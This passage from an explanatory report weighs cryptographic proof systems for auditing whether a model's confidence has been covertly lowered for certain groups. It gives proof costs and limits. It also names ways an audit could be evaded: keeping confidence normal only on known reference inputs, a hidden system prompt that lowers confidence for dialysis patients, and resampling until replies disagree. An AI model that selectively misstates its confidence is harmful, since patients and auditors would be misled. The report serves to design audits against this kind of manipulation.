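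Confidential Guardian was not among the nine, but a provider that knew the reference inputs could try the same trick, keeping the model's confidence normal on those inputs and lowering it for similar people. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data the provider has not seen costs more, but their protocol treats the reference set as public before the provider commits to a model. It would be safer if the provider committed first and the auditor then collected new data for each audit.

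### What the proofs cost

Rabanser and colleagues measured the resources the proofs use on a laptop and estimated them for the two image datasets. Multiplying the resources used per input by the size of each reference set gives the total for an audit.

| Dataset | Time per input | Data exchanged per input | Reference inputs | Whole audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB | 420 | 14 seconds, 0.2 GB |
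| Credit | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB | 9,000 | 63 minutes, 25 GB |
| Adult | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB | 9,769 | 2 hours, 47 GB |
| UTKFace | 333 s | 1.27 GB | 4,741 | 18 days, 6 TB |
| CIFAR-100 | up to 333 s | up to 1.27 GB | 10,000 | up to 39 days, 13 TB |

Auditing a small model for tabular data is practical. For the image models, Rabanser and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several machines or using a smaller reference set, but a smaller set makes gaps harder to distinguish from chance.

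### Proofs for language models

Nobody appears to have run Confidential Guardian on a language model. Proving the model's outputs would take the most computation, and other researchers have made this step much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. At that rate, a reference set of 10,000 questions would take 45 days.

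*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 253 seconds on one GPU. If 512-token questions could share proofs at the same speed per token, proving 10,000 of them would take about 22 hours. That would make the audit practical, but proving every customer's answer would still take 41 to 50 times as long as computing it.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs together reveal all of them. If the medical system published one proof for each of its 1,000 daily questions, the weights would be exposed after about 19 days. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

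Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proves about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, in windows of 1,024 tokens, for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token. At one window per question, proving the answers to 10,000 questions would take about 26 hours. By default, FlashProve proves only that a token was the model's top choice, but a calibration audit also needs that token's probability.

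Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, wants to hide a provider's prompts and the model's reasoning as well as its weights. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not finished the formal argument that this version reveals nothing. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into one part per layer so that several machines can work on it at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

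*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes the method that needs the least computation. The verifier checks only a few randomly chosen paths through the network, which takes about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that different models produce clearly different internal values. This assumption may fail here, because a provider needs only a slightly different model to lower confidence for one small group. The proof also reveals some of the weights to the verifier.

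*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to measuring calibration. It proves the value of an objective, such as a loss function, on public text while keeping the model's weights hidden. Lowering confidence in right answers raises the loss, but so does making more mistakes, so a single loss value cannot replace a reliability table.

### Further obstacles with language models

A fast proof may apply to a different model from the one customers use. Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. On multiple-choice questions, this version's gap between the raw scores of the two best options typically differed from the original's by 1.8 to 2.3. With two options, a difference of 2 can lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.55. An audit of the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about the original's confidence, so the provider would have to serve the whole-number version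 to customers.

A model may also fail the audit even though nobody has manipulated its confidence. Some of the models that Obadinma and Zhu tested had an ECE far above a tolerance of 0.03 before any attack. The provider of such a model would first have to recalibrate it and include the correction in the computation it proves.

A provider could also lower a language model's confidence without Mirage, for example with a hidden system prompt that tells the model to state low confidence whenever a patient mentions dialysis. Plain requests for low scores worked in Obadinma and Zhu's tests. The commitment must therefore cover the system prompt and any other text the provider adds, as well as the weights.

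Auditing sampling-based confidence requires a proof for each reply, so sampling ten replies per question takes about ten times as much computation. The provider also must not choose the random numbers used for sampling, or it could keep drawing until the replies disagree. Sable's proofs rule this out by showing that the model sampled its reply using a seed that the provider did not choose.
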